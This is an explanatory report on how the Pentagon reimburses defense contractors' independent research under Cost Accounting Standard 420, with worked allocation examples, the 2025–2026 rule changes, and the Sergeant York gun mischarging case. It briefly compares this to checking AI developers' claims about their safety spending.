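# Defense contractors' independent research and development under Cost Accounting Standard 420

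## Why the Pentagon pays for research it does not order

Independent research and development (IR&D) is research that a US defense contractor chooses and runs itself, without a grant to fund it or a contract that requires it. The company counts the cost as overhead, and the Department of Defense pays a share of that overhead through its existing contracts with the company. *Defense Science and Technology* (2020), a study by the Government Accountability Office, the audit arm of Congress, put these payments at $4 billion to $5 billion a year.

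Can an outsider check a company's claim about how much it spent on a certain kind of research when the company chose the work, did it with its own staff and kept the records? Anyone who reads an AI developer's account of its spending on safety research faces this question. The Pentagon faces it whenever a contractor files its costs, but it must also decide whether to pay. It has built up cost rules, a staff of auditors and a project database to help it decide, and GAO traces its efforts to attach conditions to the money back about 80 years. It is not obvious how much of this system verifies the research and how much verifies only the bookkeeping.

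### Three kinds of research at one company

A defense company may do research under three kinds of arrangement. GAO takes these categories from a 2014 report by the Defense Business Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon on management.

Under contracted R&D, the Pentagon specifies what it wants and pays a company to pursue it, using money that Congress provides for research, development, test and evaluation. This is the department's main way of getting new technology from outside. Under IR&D, the company chooses the project and the government reimburses part of the cost. In self-funded R&D, the company spends its own capital and hopes to earn it back through higher profit margins. Most self-funded R&D in the defense industry happens at companies that also have commercial divisions.

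If the Navy orders a better antenna from a radar company and specifies what it must do, the work is contracted R&D. If the company's engineers start testing a new antenna material unasked because they suspect the Navy will want one in five years, the company can treat the tests as IR&D. If the company develops a weather radar for airlines out of its profits and charges none of the cost to the government, the work is self-funded. The same engineers could do all three kinds of work in the same laboratory. The difference is who asked for the work and who pays for it, so an auditor has to start from contracts and ledgers.

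How much the government sees also depends on the label. Tim DiNapoli, a GAO director, explained in GAO's *How does Industry-Led Independent Research and Development Fit into DOD Planning?* (2020) that contractors give the Pentagon no visibility into research they do for their own commercial purposes. The Pentagon gains visibility when it pays, since a company that never asks for reimbursement has no cost claim for Pentagon auditors to test.

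The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for federal purchasing, defines IR&D as four kinds of work: basic research, applied research, development, and studies that formulate concepts for systems. It excludes the technical work of preparing a specific offer to the government. That work falls under bid and proposal costs, which contractors account for alongside IR&D and which appear next to it in most official totals.

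### How a research cost reaches a contract

Accountants divide a contractor's costs into direct and indirect. A direct cost belongs to a single contract, like the steel in a ship's hull or the wages of the welders who join it. An indirect cost supports several contracts, like the salaries of the legal department, and the company has to divide it among them. IR&D is an indirect cost because no contract requires it.

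Suppose the radar maker's work costs $200 million a year, of which $120 million is for Pentagon contracts. If the company spreads a $10 million IR&D project across all its work in proportion to cost, it charges $6 million to the Pentagon's contracts and $4 million to its work for other customers. The Pentagon's share of the research cost therefore matches its share of the business. Cost Accounting Standard 420, the federal rule on the subject, follows the same principle but specifies in more detail which parts of a company share the cost of which project.

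What happens to the $6 million depends on the type of contract. Under a cost-reimbursement contract, the government pays the company's actual allowable costs and usually a fee. Under a fixed-price contract, it pays an agreed sum whatever the work costs. That sum can still include IR&D, because contractors base their offers on overhead rates, negotiated in advance with government officials, that include projected research costs. If the company does less research than it projected, the price normally stands.

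The Defense Contract Audit Agency (DCAA) checks a company's actual costs after the fact when the contract price is not fixed, according to its *Report to Congress on FY 2024 Activities* (2025). The lack of this check on fixed-price contracts probably does less harm at a company that has both types, because its research costs sit in a common pool and an audit of the pool serves every contract that draws on it. A company that sells only at fixed prices may never have its actual costs checked.

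A cost has to pass three tests before the government will pay it.

- It must be allowable, meaning that the rules permit it. The costs of an advertising campaign to promote the company fail, because a statute forbids the Pentagon to reimburse them; the DoD Office of Inspector General (2025) examined how well the five largest contractors had kept to that ban.
- It must be allocable, meaning that it bears a fair relation to the contract charged. The rent on a plant that makes only airliner seats has no place on a submarine contract.
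- It must be reasonable, meaning that a prudent business would pay it. An engineer's ordinary air fare to a test range passes, and a chartered jet for the same trip probably does not.

All three concern the cost, so an IR&D project can pass them even if it fails or is a dull one the company would have been wiser to skip. In a 2016 law, Congress moved further toward presuming payment by directing the Pentagon to treat IR&D as "a fair and reasonable, and allowable, indirect expense", although GAO judged that this wording only streamlined the earlier language.

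### The reasons for paying, and a sceptic's reply

The Pentagon can order only research that someone in the government has already thought of, and engineers at the companies may see a possibility years earlier. For this reason, the Pentagon has long treated IR&D as a key source of innovation, and Congress has barred it from writing rules that infringe on a contractor's freedom to choose its technologies. A 1991 statute listed what lawmakers hoped to get in return, including better weapons, cheaper weapons, a stronger industrial base and more technology with both military and civilian uses.

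GAO lists several products that grew out of IR&D, including Northrop Grumman's Advanced Anti-Radiation Guided Missile, a Sikorsky technology program for large helicopters, and the gallium nitride circuits used in Raytheon's latest radars.

Another argument for reimbursing this research is fairness. An ordinary manufacturer recovers its research spending through the prices it charges, but a contractor on a cost-reimbursement contract receives only its allowable costs plus a fee. If the government did not allow research costs, the contractor would have to fund research out of its fee and would have reason to do very little.

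Sceptics argue that defense firms would do much of this research anyway, and GAO's description of the firms' incentives supports them. The Pentagon is often a contractor's main or only customer, so a company that wants the next contract has to study what the Pentagon will want to buy, even without reimbursement. To that extent, the payments add little research and mostly shift its cost to taxpayers. GAO did not go that far, but it wrote that gaps in the Pentagon's information called into question what the department had gained from the tens of billions of dollars it reimbursed over a decade. The Pentagon had conceded in a 2010 memorandum that it lacked sufficient insight into the projects. The list of successful products does not refute the sceptics' argument, because it cannot show what Raytheon or Northrop Grumman would have done without the money.

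Dependence on one customer can also lead contractors to invest too little in research, because an idea that fails to interest the Pentagon may have no other buyer. The argument that contractors would fund their research anyway therefore seems stronger for modest projects close to a foreseeable sale than for long-range ones. GAO found, however, that the projects in the Pentagon's database were generally incremental, by which it meant lower-risk work intended for quick use in near-term products. Companies would be most likely to fund such projects themselves. The ceilings that the Pentagon negotiated with its contractors between 1970 and 1992 provide direct evidence on whether the payments raise total research spending.

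Whether the payments change companies' plans matters less for verification. Even if they didn't, they would give the government a reason to inspect a company's books and the company a reason to keep them in a form that auditors accept. They would also tempt the company to classify as much of its spending as possible as research, so the auditors' main job is to catch overstatement. A developer that wanted credit for its safety work would also be tempted to overstate it.

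### How much money is involved

IR&D has no line of its own in the research budget. Contractors charge it as overhead, so some of it is included in the cost of contracts that Congress funds for other purposes, such as buying finished weapons. Official totals therefore come from contractors' cost submissions, and these totals do not all measure the same thing.

The $4 billion to $5 billion that GAO reported is the amount the Pentagon reimbursed. Those reimbursements grew by an average of about 12 percent a year from 2014 to 2018, while the Pentagon's own science and technology funding grew by about 5 percent a year. GAO put the science and technology funding at roughly $15 billion a year in 2020.

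DCAA's annual reports to Congress give a larger figure, which is contractors' allowable costs before they are divided among customers. The March 2025 report put allowable IR&D for fiscal year 2023 at $7.87 billion, and bid and proposal costs at another $4.11 billion. These totals include only contractors that itemized the costs in their submissions, so they understate the full amount.

An older Pentagon table, the *Summary of DoD Independent Research and Development and Bid Proposal Costs Incurred*, shows how the measures relate. For major contractors in 2012 and 2013, it lists how much the companies spent, how much of that the rules allowed, and how much the Pentagon paid.

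| Contractor fiscal year | What the figure counts | IR&D ($ billion) | Bid and proposal ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Costs incurred by major contractors | 5.57 | 2.88 |
| 2013 | Allowable part of those costs | 4.73 | 2.85 |
| 2013 | Part borne by the Pentagon | 3.14 | 1.85 |
| 2022 | Allowable costs, itemizing contractors | 9.28 | 3.84 |
| 2023 | Allowable costs, itemizing contractors | 7.87 | 4.11 |

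In 2013 the Pentagon bore about 66 percent of allowable IR&D and accounted for about 69 percent of the same contractors' sales (both figures include weapons sold to foreign governments through the Pentagon). That is roughly what one would expect if research costs are spread in proportion to sales. If the Pentagon bore the same share in 2023, its part of the $7.87 billion would have been about $5.2 billion, a little above GAO's range. This estimate is crude because the 2013 and 2023 figures cover different sets of contractors.

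The apparent fall in IR&D from 2022 to 2023 may reflect which contractors itemized their costs in each year more than any retreat from research. The 2022 figure comes from DCAA's *Report to Congress on FY 2023 Activities* (2024). In both years, IR&D made up 5.4 percent of the contractors' total indirect costs, a share that should have dropped if companies had cut research in particular. Those shares imply that total indirect costs also fell, from about $172 billion to about $146 billion, even though bid and proposal costs rose.

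By any of these measures, IR&D is small compared with the research the Pentagon funds directly. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on research funding reports $143.7 billion in funding for research, development, test and evaluation in fiscal year 2025.

### Who sets the rules and who checks

Four government bodies handle most of the administration of IR&D. The Cost Accounting Standards Board writes the standards on how contractors measure their costs, assign them to accounting periods and allocate them to contracts. DCAA, with about 4,000 employees, audits the costs and advises contracting officers, but has no say in which companies win contracts. The Defense Contract Management Agency (DCMA) employs most of the administrative contracting officers, who negotiate overhead rates and decide what the government will pay. The Defense Technical Information Center (DTIC)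 runs the database in which large contractors must list their IR&D projects.

Recent documents from some of these bodies call the Department of Defense the "Department of War", a name that Executive Order 14347 introduced on September 5, 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on the department's audits describes the new name as a secondary designation. DCAA now places itself under the Under Secretary of War (Comptroller). The department kept the older name in its *Agency Financial Report Fiscal Year 2025* because the statutes still use it.

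In September 2026 the Pentagon announced a plan to replace government-unique accounting standards with generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP), the rules that commercial firms follow in their financial statements. Cohn (2026) reported in *Pentagon to start using U.S. GAAP instead of cost accounting* that the aim is to make it easier to do business with companies. In July the Cost Accounting Standards Board had already dropped some requirements that largely duplicated GAAP.

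GAO's *Cost Accounting Standards* (December 2026) notes, however, that the two sets of rules serve different purposes. GAAP governs how a firm recognizes and measures the costs it reports to investors, while the government's standards govern how those costs are assigned to particular contracts. Financial statements can show a company's total research spending, but they do not divide the cost of a radar project between the Navy and an airline. If the Pentagon gave up its own standards, it would need another way to do this. David Berteau, a former Pentagon official, called the plan "a huge step" in Federal News Network's *DoD moves to replace government-unique accounting standards with GAAP* (2026), but expected "a long journey" before it reached actual contracts.

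## How Cost Accounting Standard 420 charges a research project to contracts

Before 1979, defense contractors could divide their research costs among contracts in many ways, and the choice affected how much the government paid. The Cost Accounting Standards Board published Standard 420 on September 25, 1979, to narrow the choice. GovCWiki's *Cost Accounting Standard 420* reproduces the long preamble in which the Board gave its reasons.

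Congress had worried for years about the cost of IR&D and bid and proposal work, for which the government reimbursed 90 large companies about $1.2 billion in 1978. An earlier GAO study had sorted reported problems in government contract accounting into 23 subjects, and the subject that included IR&D and bids had the most. People disagreed about what work counted, which costs belonged to a project and how to divide those costs among contracts.

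The Board's staff read the disclosure statements in which contractors describe their accounting practices. Some companies allocated research costs based on sales, others based on total cost, direct labor dollars, hours worked or headcount.

To see why this matters, suppose a radar company has a business unit with three contracts.

- Contract A, a cost-reimbursement contract with the Navy, costs $300 million a year.
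- Contract B, a fixed-price contract with the Army, costs $100 million.
- Contract C, which supplies weather radars to an airline, also costs $100 million.

The unit spends $25 million on IR&D. If it allocates this sum by cost, the Navy contract bears 60 percent, or $15 million. If 80 percent of the staff work on the Navy contract, because the airline's radars consist mostly of purchased parts, allocating the sum by headcount would charge that contract $20 million, so the Navy would pay $5 million more for the same research.

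Many companies told the Board that its existing standards on overhead already dealt with this. The Board replied that IR&D was important enough to have its rules in one place.

### The work that qualifies

The Federal Acquisition Regulation's cost principle for IR&D, *31.205-18 Independent research and development and bid and proposal costs* (2026), defines each of the four kinds of work that qualify.

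- **Basic research** aims at scientific knowledge for its own sake, without a practical application as its main goal.
- **Applied research** tries to exploit scientific discoveries or improvements in technology, and to advance the state of the art. It leaves out work whose main aim is to design or test a specific item for sale, which counts as development.
- **Development** uses scientific and technical knowledge to design, prototype, test or evaluate a new or improved product or service that has to meet specific requirements. It leaves out subcontracted work done only to create a second source for an existing product. It also leaves out work on manufacturing processes and equipment that the company does not intend to sell.
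- **Systems and other concept formulation studies** are analyses that support particular IR&D efforts or look for desirable new systems and improvements to existing ones.

CAS 420 lists three kinds of work rather than four because it combines basic and applied research. This doesn't affect payment, and a company gains nothing by calling applied research basic, because all four kinds go into the same pool on the same terms. Payment depends instead on whether the work counts as independent research and development at all.

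If the radar company's engineers develop a better way to solder circuit boards in their own factory, for example, the company accounts for the work as manufacturing and production engineering, which has a separate cost principle, rather than as IR&D. IR&D also excludes work on a particular bid and work that a contract requires or a grant sponsors.

A company can also do IR&D jointly with others, and its costs qualify if the work would have qualified had the company done it alone. DCAA's *Independent Research & Development and Bid & Proposal Costs* (2014), a chapter of the agency's audit guidebook, adds that the company should leave out any part of a joint project that the government performs.

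### What goes into the cost of a project

The standard, in *Part 9904* of the federal acquisition rules, requires a company to collect the cost of each research project separately, although it may combine projects too small to matter. One commentator warned the Board that small contractors might lack the systems to do this, but the Board's staff had visited more than 50 contractors, and all of them already kept their research costs by project.

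The requirement to account for costs by project is probably the most useful one in the standard for verifying them. It lets an auditor compare a month of an engineer's wages with a described piece of work and ask the engineer about it. If the company recorded only a total for the laboratory, the auditor could check that the money had been spent but would have trouble finding out what it was for.

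Suppose the $25 million consists of $10 million for Project P, on a new antenna material, and $15 million for Project Q, on signal processing. The cost of Project P adds up as follows.

| Element of Project P | Cost ($ million) |
|---|---|
| Wages of the engineers and technicians | 5 |
| Engineering overhead, at 60 percent of wages | 3 |
| Materials and test services | 2 |
| Total | 10 |

The company must calculate a research project's cost as it would a contract's. If it charges engineers' wages directly to contracts, it charges them directly to research projects too. The project's cost also includes its share of overhead, such as laboratory rent and supervisors' salaries.

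The Board illustrated the rule with an engineering department that normally treats typing as overhead. The department assigns several typists full time to a proposal and charges their wages directly to it. The standard forbids this because the department does not charge typing directly to its contracts. If the direct charge were allowed, the proposal would bear the full cost of its own typists and, through overhead, a share of the cost of the department's other typists.

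A research project is treated like a contract, except that it bears none of the business unit's G&A expense, the cost of running the unit as a whole. One commentator objected that a project with its own account should bear G&A as any contract does. Most of those who commented on the point argued that research benefits the whole unit, much as its management does, so it makes little sense to add one general cost to another, and the Board agreed.

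This rule has little effect on the government's bill. Suppose the radar unit has $40 million of G&A. Under the standard, its three contracts bear that $40 million and the $25 million of research, or $65 million in all. If the two projects had to absorb G&A at the same rate as the contracts, about $1.9 million would move into the research accounts, and reported IR&D would rise to $26.9 million. The contracts would still bear $65 million, in the same shares as before, because the company spreads both pools over the same base.

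The label mattered to companies in 1979 because the government then negotiated ceilings on the IR&D and bid costs it would reimburse, and any G&A included in a project would have used up part of the ceiling. The treatment of G&A also affects comparisons, since two companies could do the same research and report totals several percent apart.

### From the home office to the divisions

A large contractor usually has several segments, such as divisions or subsidiaries, that report to a home office. Some of its research serves only one segment, and some serves the whole company. The standard requires the company to allocate research costs to segments based on the "beneficial or causal relationship" between them, so that a segment pays for research that it benefits from or brought about.

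If the company can identify a home-office project with particular segments, it charges the project's cost to those segments. It allocates the cost of other home-office projects among all segments, using the same base it uses for the home office's residual expenses, such as the chief executive's salary.

Suppose the radar company has radar, missile and airliner-seat segments, and this base assigns them 50, 30 and 20 percent. A $20 million project on battery materials that might help all three would cost the radar segment $10 million, the missile segment $6 million and the seat segment $4 million.

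If the batteries have no use in airliner seats, only the radar and missile segments should bear the project's cost. The standard does not specify how to divide a cost among only some of the segments. DCAA accepts any base that reasonably approximates benefit or cause, including production labor hours, total cost or the base for residual expenses. Under the residual expense base, the radar segment would bear $12.5 million and the missile segment $7.5 million. Deciding that the seat segment does not benefit moves $4 million of cost from a commercial business to two military ones, so an auditor has reason to ask how the company reached that decision.

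If a segment's own IR&D project benefits other segments, the segment transfers the project's cost to the home office, which divides it among the segments that benefit. The company may instead charge those segments directly if the result is substantially the same. But if a segment does work for another segment's project, the standard treats the work much like a sale. The segment doing the work adds its own G&A and transfers the full cost to the other segment.

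The Board wanted more uniform accounting at central research laboratories in particular, which commonly do research both for the company as a whole and for individual segments. Suppose a company's central laboratory runs an experiment that costs $1 million before G&A, and its G&A rate is 8 percent. If the experiment is part of the laboratory's own research plan for the benefit of the company, the company records it at $1 million. If the laboratory runs the same experiment only to support the missile segment's project, it charges that segment $1.08 million.

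One commentator wanted the Board to ignore these distinctions and have contractors pool all IR&D costs at the home office and spread them over the entire business. The commentator hoped to deter frivolous projects and projects of doubtful military value in divisions where the government would otherwise bear most of the cost.

Suppose a division works only for the Pentagon and starts a $10 million project. Under the Board's rule, Pentagon contracts bear the whole cost. If the company instead pooled its research costs and did 60 percent of its business with the Pentagon, commercial work would bear $4 million, and managers would have more reason to ask whether the project was worth doing.

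The Board rejected the commentator's idea because its staff had often found research that clearly benefited only one or a few segments. The Board was surely right about who benefits, since a division that makes airliner seats has no reason to pay for research on a missile seeker. But the commentator had a point that a company has a reason to avoid waste, whether or not an auditor is watching, when it bears part of the cost of its own research. The Board's rule weakens that incentive most in the divisions that depend most on government work.

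### From a division to its contracts

A business unit adds its own project costs to any share from the home office to form its IR&D pool. It then spreads the pool over its contracts, using the same base as for G&A. A common base is total cost input, which covers all the costs of producing goods and services except G&A.

The Board first proposed requiring every contractor to use total cost input as the base. Most commentators objected and asked to use whatever base they already used for G&A, and the Board agreed. The base can therefore differ between companies, but each business unit uses the same one for research and G&A.

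The Board also considered allocating research costs to product lines, which would have been more precise because the cost of a radar project would have gone only to radars. The Pentagon advised against it. It had tried to use product lines before 1970 and reported "endless arguments with contractors" about where one line ended and another began. The two sides usually settled by defining a product line that included all the work in the plant. The Board dropped the idea, so the standard allocates costs by benefit only down to the business unit and then mostly relies on an average.

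In the radar unit, the pool is $25 million and the three contracts cost $500 million, so the research rate is 25/500, or 5 percent. The middle column of the table shows the charge to each contract at this rate. The last column shows the charges under a special allocation, which assigns all of Project Q to the airline contract.

| Contract | Contract cost before research and G&A ($ million) | Research at the ordinary 5 percent rate ($ million) | Research if C bears all of Q ($ million) |
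|---|---|---|---|
| A: Navy, cost-reimbursement | 300 | 15 | 7.5 |
| B: Army, fixed-price | 100 | 5 | 2.5 |
| C: airline, commercial | 100 | 5 | 15 |
| Total | 500 | 25 | 25 |

The contractor bills the Navy for the $15 million charged to the Navy contract. The Navy reimburses the costs if they are allowable, allocable and reasonable.

### How a charge to a fixed-price contract reaches the government

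The Army also pays for research, but only through the price it agreed to at the start. The law firm Schwabe's *Part 31* (2025), a marked-up comparison of the old and new cost principles, shows that officials use the principles to price a contract when they analyze its costs, and to settle costs later if a clause in the contract calls for it. An ordinary fixed-price contract involves only the pricing.

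Before the Army signs the contract, the radar company submits an estimate that includes research at 5 percent. If the officials accept the estimate, the price includes about $5 million of expected research cost. Another of the Board's standards, CAS 401, requires the company to estimate costs by the same practices it uses in its books. It cannot allocate research cost by headcount when it prices the Army contract and then allocate the actual cost another way.

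If the company cancels Project Q before spending anything on it, the pool falls to $10 million and the rate to 2 percent. The charge to the Navy contract drops from $15 million to $6 million, and the Navy keeps the difference. The charge to the Army contract drops from $5 million to $2 million, but the contract price stays the same, so the company keeps $3 million. If the company spends more than it forecast, it bears the Army contract's share of the excess.

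The charge to the Army contract still affects the Navy, because the company cannot bill Navy work for costs it assigns to Army work. This gives the company a reason to move costs from Army work to Navy work.

Suppose the Army contract requires $10 million of engineering, but the company records it as IR&D. The pool rises to $35 million and the Army contract's cost falls to $90 million. The research rate becomes 35/490, or about 7.1 percent, and the Navy contract's charge rises from $15 million to about $21.4 million. The Navy pays about $6.4 million toward engineering that the Army has already bought. DCAA warns its auditors that this kind of mischarging is more likely when the work belongs to a fixed-price contract, a commercial contract or a contract that may overrun its cost.

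If the Army chose the radar in a competition and accepted the price without analyzing its costs, officials would have had no reason to apply the cost principles to the research estimate. The price might still cover $5 million or more of research.

### Special allocations

The ordinary rate is an average, so it can be badly wrong for a particular project. Under that rate, the Navy contract bears $9 million of Project Q's cost. If the project's signal processing turns out to help only the airline's weather radars, the Navy gets nothing for that money.

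The standard allows the government and the contractor to agree on a special allocation if a contract receives significantly more or less benefit than the ordinary charge reflects. The company then removes the agreed amount from the pool and the contract from the base. In the example, the company charges the $15 million cost of Project Q to the airline contract and spreads the $10 million cost of Project P over the $400 million of Navy and Army work. The rate is 2.5 percent (10/400), so the Navy contract is charged $7.5 million.

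Because the airline contract leaves the base, it is charged nothing for Project P, even if its radars will use the new antenna material. If the airline contract had stayed in the base, the rate for Project P would have been 10/500, or 2 percent, and the Navy contract would have been charged $6 million. The Navy therefore saves its $9 million share of Project Q but pays $1.5 million more for Project P. In this unit, a special allocation to the airline contract saves the Navy money only if it exceeds the $5 million that the airline contract would otherwise have been charged.

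Both sides must agree to a special allocation, and here the company has little reason to. It would lose $7.5 million of reimbursement from the Navy, and it probably could not raise the price the airline has already accepted. The incentive reverses if a project helps a cost-reimbursement contract more than average, because the government would pay more under a special allocation. Companies therefore probably propose special allocations mostly in such cases, and contracting officers propose them in the others.

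The same option exists when a home office allocates research costs to its segments. In one of the Board's illustrations, a company and its contracting officer agree that home-office research is unrelated to one segment. The company removes that segment from the base and spreads the research cost over the others.

### Research from earlier years

A company must charge research costs in the period it incurs them. Otherwise, it could wait for a year in which the government would pay more of the cost. If the radar unit's Navy work grew to $800 million next year while its other contracts stayed the same size, the Navy contract's share of the unit's cost would rise from 60 to 80 percent. If the company could wait until then to charge the $15 million cost of Project Q, it would charge $12 million to the Navy contract instead of $9 million.

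Contractors must assign bid and proposal costs to the accounting period in which they incur them, without exception. The same rule applies to IR&D costs, except where other laws and regulations permit otherwise. The cost principle permits one exception: a contractor may recover IR&D costs from earlier periods if it developed a specific product at its own risk and expected to recover those costs through the product's price.

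Suppose a company with no government business spends $30 million to develop a drone and expects to sell 300 of them. It could assign $100,000 of development cost to each drone. If the Army then buys 50, its share is $5 million. The company has to meet four conditions to allocate the cost this way.

- It can identify the total development cost of the product.
- It spreads that cost over sales in a reasonable way.
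- While it was developing the product, it had no government business or charged no IR&D to government contracts except in this product-by-product way.
- It charges none of its current IR&D to government work except in the same way.

The last two conditions prevent the company from recovering the same research cost twice, through overhead and through the price of the drone. The condition on spreading the cost relies on a sales forecast. If the company expected to sell only 100 drones, the development cost per drone would be $300,000, and the Army's share would rise to $15 million. An official who accepts deferred costs has to document the reasons, and most contracts other than fixed-price ones have to state the amount.

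The Board had wanted a more general rule, and in May 1979 it proposed deferring development costs that met certain criteria. Most commentators liked the idea as long as the contractor alone could decide when to use it. The Board refused because optional deferral would have defeated the purpose of a uniform standard. Many commentators also criticized the proposed criteria, but none could suggest others that were objective enough. The Board left deferral to the agencies and planned more research.

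Some commentators also pointed out that commercial accounting rules already required companies to charge research as a current expense. The Board answered in its preamble that those rules covered financial reports for outsiders and did not settle how to price a contract. In practice, companies charge research at much the same time under both systems.

### Contracts that the standards do not cover

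The Board's standards apply in full only to contracts under full CAS coverage, which depends on the size of a company's awards. But the cost principle incorporates CAS 420 and extends most of it to other contracts, so smaller contractors are also restricted in how they account for research.

If a small sonar company with no contract that requires it to follow CAS 420 wins a cost-reimbursement contract, it must still follow most of the standard under the cost principle. It must record its research costs by project, calculate them as it would a contract's costs but without G&A, and charge them in the right year. It is exempt only from the two paragraphs on how to allocate general research costs from a home office to its segments and from a business unit to its contracts.

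The replacement rules allocate costs in nearly the same way. The company spreads the cost of independent research and development (IR&D) over the base that the profit center that did the research uses for general and administrative (G&A) expenses. If the research clearly benefits other profit centers or the whole company, the company allocates the cost through those centers' G&A or the corporate G&A. If the result is inequitable, the contracting officer may approve a different base.

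If the sonar company already holds a contract that requires compliance with CAS 420, its new contract must follow the entire standard, even if the new contract alone would not be subject to CAS. A company therefore does not need separate sets of research accounts for large and small contracts.

This extension does not apply to every sale to the government. A company that sells a finished product at a catalog price, without a cost analysis, may never have to show anyone a project account.

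### Whether the 2026 changes alter these rules

The government has been rewriting the Federal Acquisition Regulation since 2025 to make it shorter and plainer. Bloomberg Law's *FAR Rewrite Upends R&D Rules, Keeps Most Tax and Cost Provisions* (2025) reported that agencies would adopt the new text part by part through deviations, which let them depart from the existing regulation before the government issues formal rules.

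The rewrite changes the wording of the IR&D rules but not the accounting. In Schwabe's comparison, the only change to the definition of IR&D cost is that the names of the four kinds of work are capitalized. The revised cost principle mostly replaces "shall" with "must" and rearranges some paragraphs. It still incorporates CAS 420, with the same two exceptions for contracts outside full coverage and the same four conditions for deferred costs. The official regulation that took effect on March 13, 2026, keeps the older wording. Every figure in the radar example would be the same under either version.

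Formal rulemaking has also begun. The law firm Wiley described proposed rules for 20 parts of the regulation in *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026). The first group covers Parts 1, 2, 4, 33, 39, 40 and 53, but not Part 31, which contains the cost principles.

The Cost Accounting Standards Board has made larger changes to other standards. Its July 2026 rule on overlaps with GAAP repealed all or most of four standards, on matters such as depreciation and paid leave, as Smith reported in *CAS Board Finalizes Rule Aligning 4 Cost Accounting Standards With GAAP* (2026). Such an overlap would be harder to find in CAS 420, because most of it covers how to divide costs among segments and contracts.

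In September the Board also raised the contract values at which its standards apply, and GAO expects fewer contracts and contractors to fall under them. The change should affect research accounting less than CAS coverage as a whole, because a cost-reimbursement contract that drops out of coverage remains subject to most of CAS 420 through the cost principle. If the Board repealed CAS 420, however, the cost principle would incorporate a rule that no longer existed, and officials who wanted to keep the standard's requirements would have to write them into the Federal Acquisition Regulation.

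## Disputes over what counts as independent research

Under CAS 420, a company spreads the costs in its research pool across its contracts, so the government can overpay if the pool includes costs that don't belong there, even when the company follows the allocation rules. When the radar company moved $10 million of engineering from its fixed-price Army contract into the pool, the charge to its Navy contract rose by $6.4 million.

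Suppose the $10 million is an overrun, because the Army's radar proved harder to build than the company expected. Under a fixed-price contract, the company should bear all of it. By calling it IR&D, the company gets the Navy to pay almost two-thirds of it. Its reported research also rises by 40 percent, from $25 million to $35 million, although the company has done no additional research.

The temptation to relabel grows with the share of a company's work that the government pays for at cost. If the unit had $900 million of Navy work, the same Army contract and no airline business, relabelling would recover $9.3 million of the $10 million.

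### What a contract requires

The definition of IR&D excludes work "required in the performance of a contract", and lawyers have argued for decades about what that covers. Contracts rarely list all the engineering behind a product. For example, an airline might order radars that work in heavy rain, and the company might be able to build them only if it finishes Project Q, a $15 million signal-processing effort that the contract does not mention.

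If "required" means the contract itself must call for the work, Project Q is still IR&D and the Navy contract's research charge stays at $15 million. If it also covers work the company needs to do to fulfil the contract, the whole cost of Project Q is charged to the airline contract. The pool then falls to $10 million, the base rises to $515 million, and the Navy contract's research charge drops to about $5.8 million. The airline pays the same price either way, so the company loses the $9.2 million that the Navy no longer pays.

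Until 1971, the Pentagon's rules excluded from independent research only work that a contract, grant or other arrangement sponsored. That year, they began to exclude work "required in performance of" a contract as well. Judge Bryson (2010), in *ATK Thiokol, Inc. v. United States*, recounted how the Pentagon committee in charge of the rules chose this phrase. The committee first proposed "in support of", but industry representatives objected that this was too broad. After it settled on "required in performance of", it rejected industry's request to specify work "specifically required by contract provisions" and a request from the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, to add work that a contract "implicitly required". The Cost Accounting Standards Board copied the phrase into CAS 420 in 1979 without explaining it.

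GAO pressed its view again in 1974, when it criticized Pratt & Whitney for charging to IR&D the design work on commercial aircraft engines that it was already under contract to deliver. The Navy agreed with GAO about what the rule meant, but argued that the work went beyond what the orders called for. By 1977, contractors were unwilling to certify that their research programs included nothing that a contract implicitly required, because they thought "implicitly" could cover almost anything. GAO still wanted the Pentagon to add the word to the rule. The Pentagon replied that the word would make the definition too imprecise and that a new study might produce a better one. In *United States v. Newport News Shipbuilding, Inc.* (2003), Judge Ellis described this exchange and noted that the rule was never clarified.

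### The Sergeant York gun

In January 1978 the Army gave General Dynamics and Ford Aerospace identical $39 million contracts to develop prototypes of the Division Air Defense (DIVAD) gun, meant to protect troops from helicopters and small aircraft. Ford won the production contract in 1981 with its version, the Sergeant York. When the Pentagon cancelled the gun in August 1985, investigators were already looking into how General Dynamics had accounted for its losing prototypes.

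General Dynamics spent more than $39 million and charged some of the work to IR&D and to bid and proposal accounts. DCAA concluded in 1984 that the company had shifted about $3 million of contract costs into indirect accounts in 1979 and 1980. In December 1985 a grand jury indicted the company and four current and former executives. The charges were one count of conspiracy and six of making false statements, each with a maximum penalty of five years in prison and a $10,000 fine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Director of NASA, 3 Others Indicted*. One of the executives, James Beggs, had since become head of NASA and had to resign.

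The prosecutors argued that the company had agreed to do the work for a fixed price, so any cost above $39 million had to come out of its profit. But the contract was labeled "firm fixed price (best efforts)" and did not define "best efforts". The company's lawyers told the prosecutors before the indictment that this wording mattered. The prosecutors thought the company had come up with the argument after the fact, and none of the government witnesses they had interviewed supported it.

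In *United States of America v. General Dynamics Corporation* (1987), the trial judge wanted the Armed Services Board of Contract Appeals, a tribunal for contract disputes, to interpret the contract before the criminal case continued. On appeal to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, the majority ruled that he could not make the prosecution wait for the board. The judges recognized, however, that if the contract allowed the company to move the costs, the company's statements about them were not false.

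Meanwhile, General Dynamics and Ford had requested documents from the Pentagon under the Freedom of Information Act. The search turned up 114 boxes of records that the Army had not given the prosecutors, who had asked for all relevant documents in August 1985. The Army had stored these records apart from the main files for lack of space, and some of the offices involved had since changed their names.

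William Weld, head of the Justice Department's Criminal Division, said in testimony printed in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Securities Laws Enforcement and Defense Contractors* (1988) that prosecutors had learned the contract allowed General Dynamics to stop work once it had spent $39 million, as long as it had done its best. Government witnesses would have testified that $39 million was too little and that officials had expected large overruns. Lower-level staff at the Army and the company had reached an understanding that the company could charge at least part of the overruns to IR&D and bid accounts.

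Negotiators had deleted the "best efforts" wording at one point and put it back when the bidders objected, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Drops Prosecution in Sgt. York Gun Fraud Case*. Some analysts had warned that a company could deliver a "bucket of bolts" and still comply.

The prosecutors had also argued that the work was not legitimate IR&D or bid work, but their experts now concluded that it would have qualified if there had been no contract. The government dropped all charges in mid-1987.

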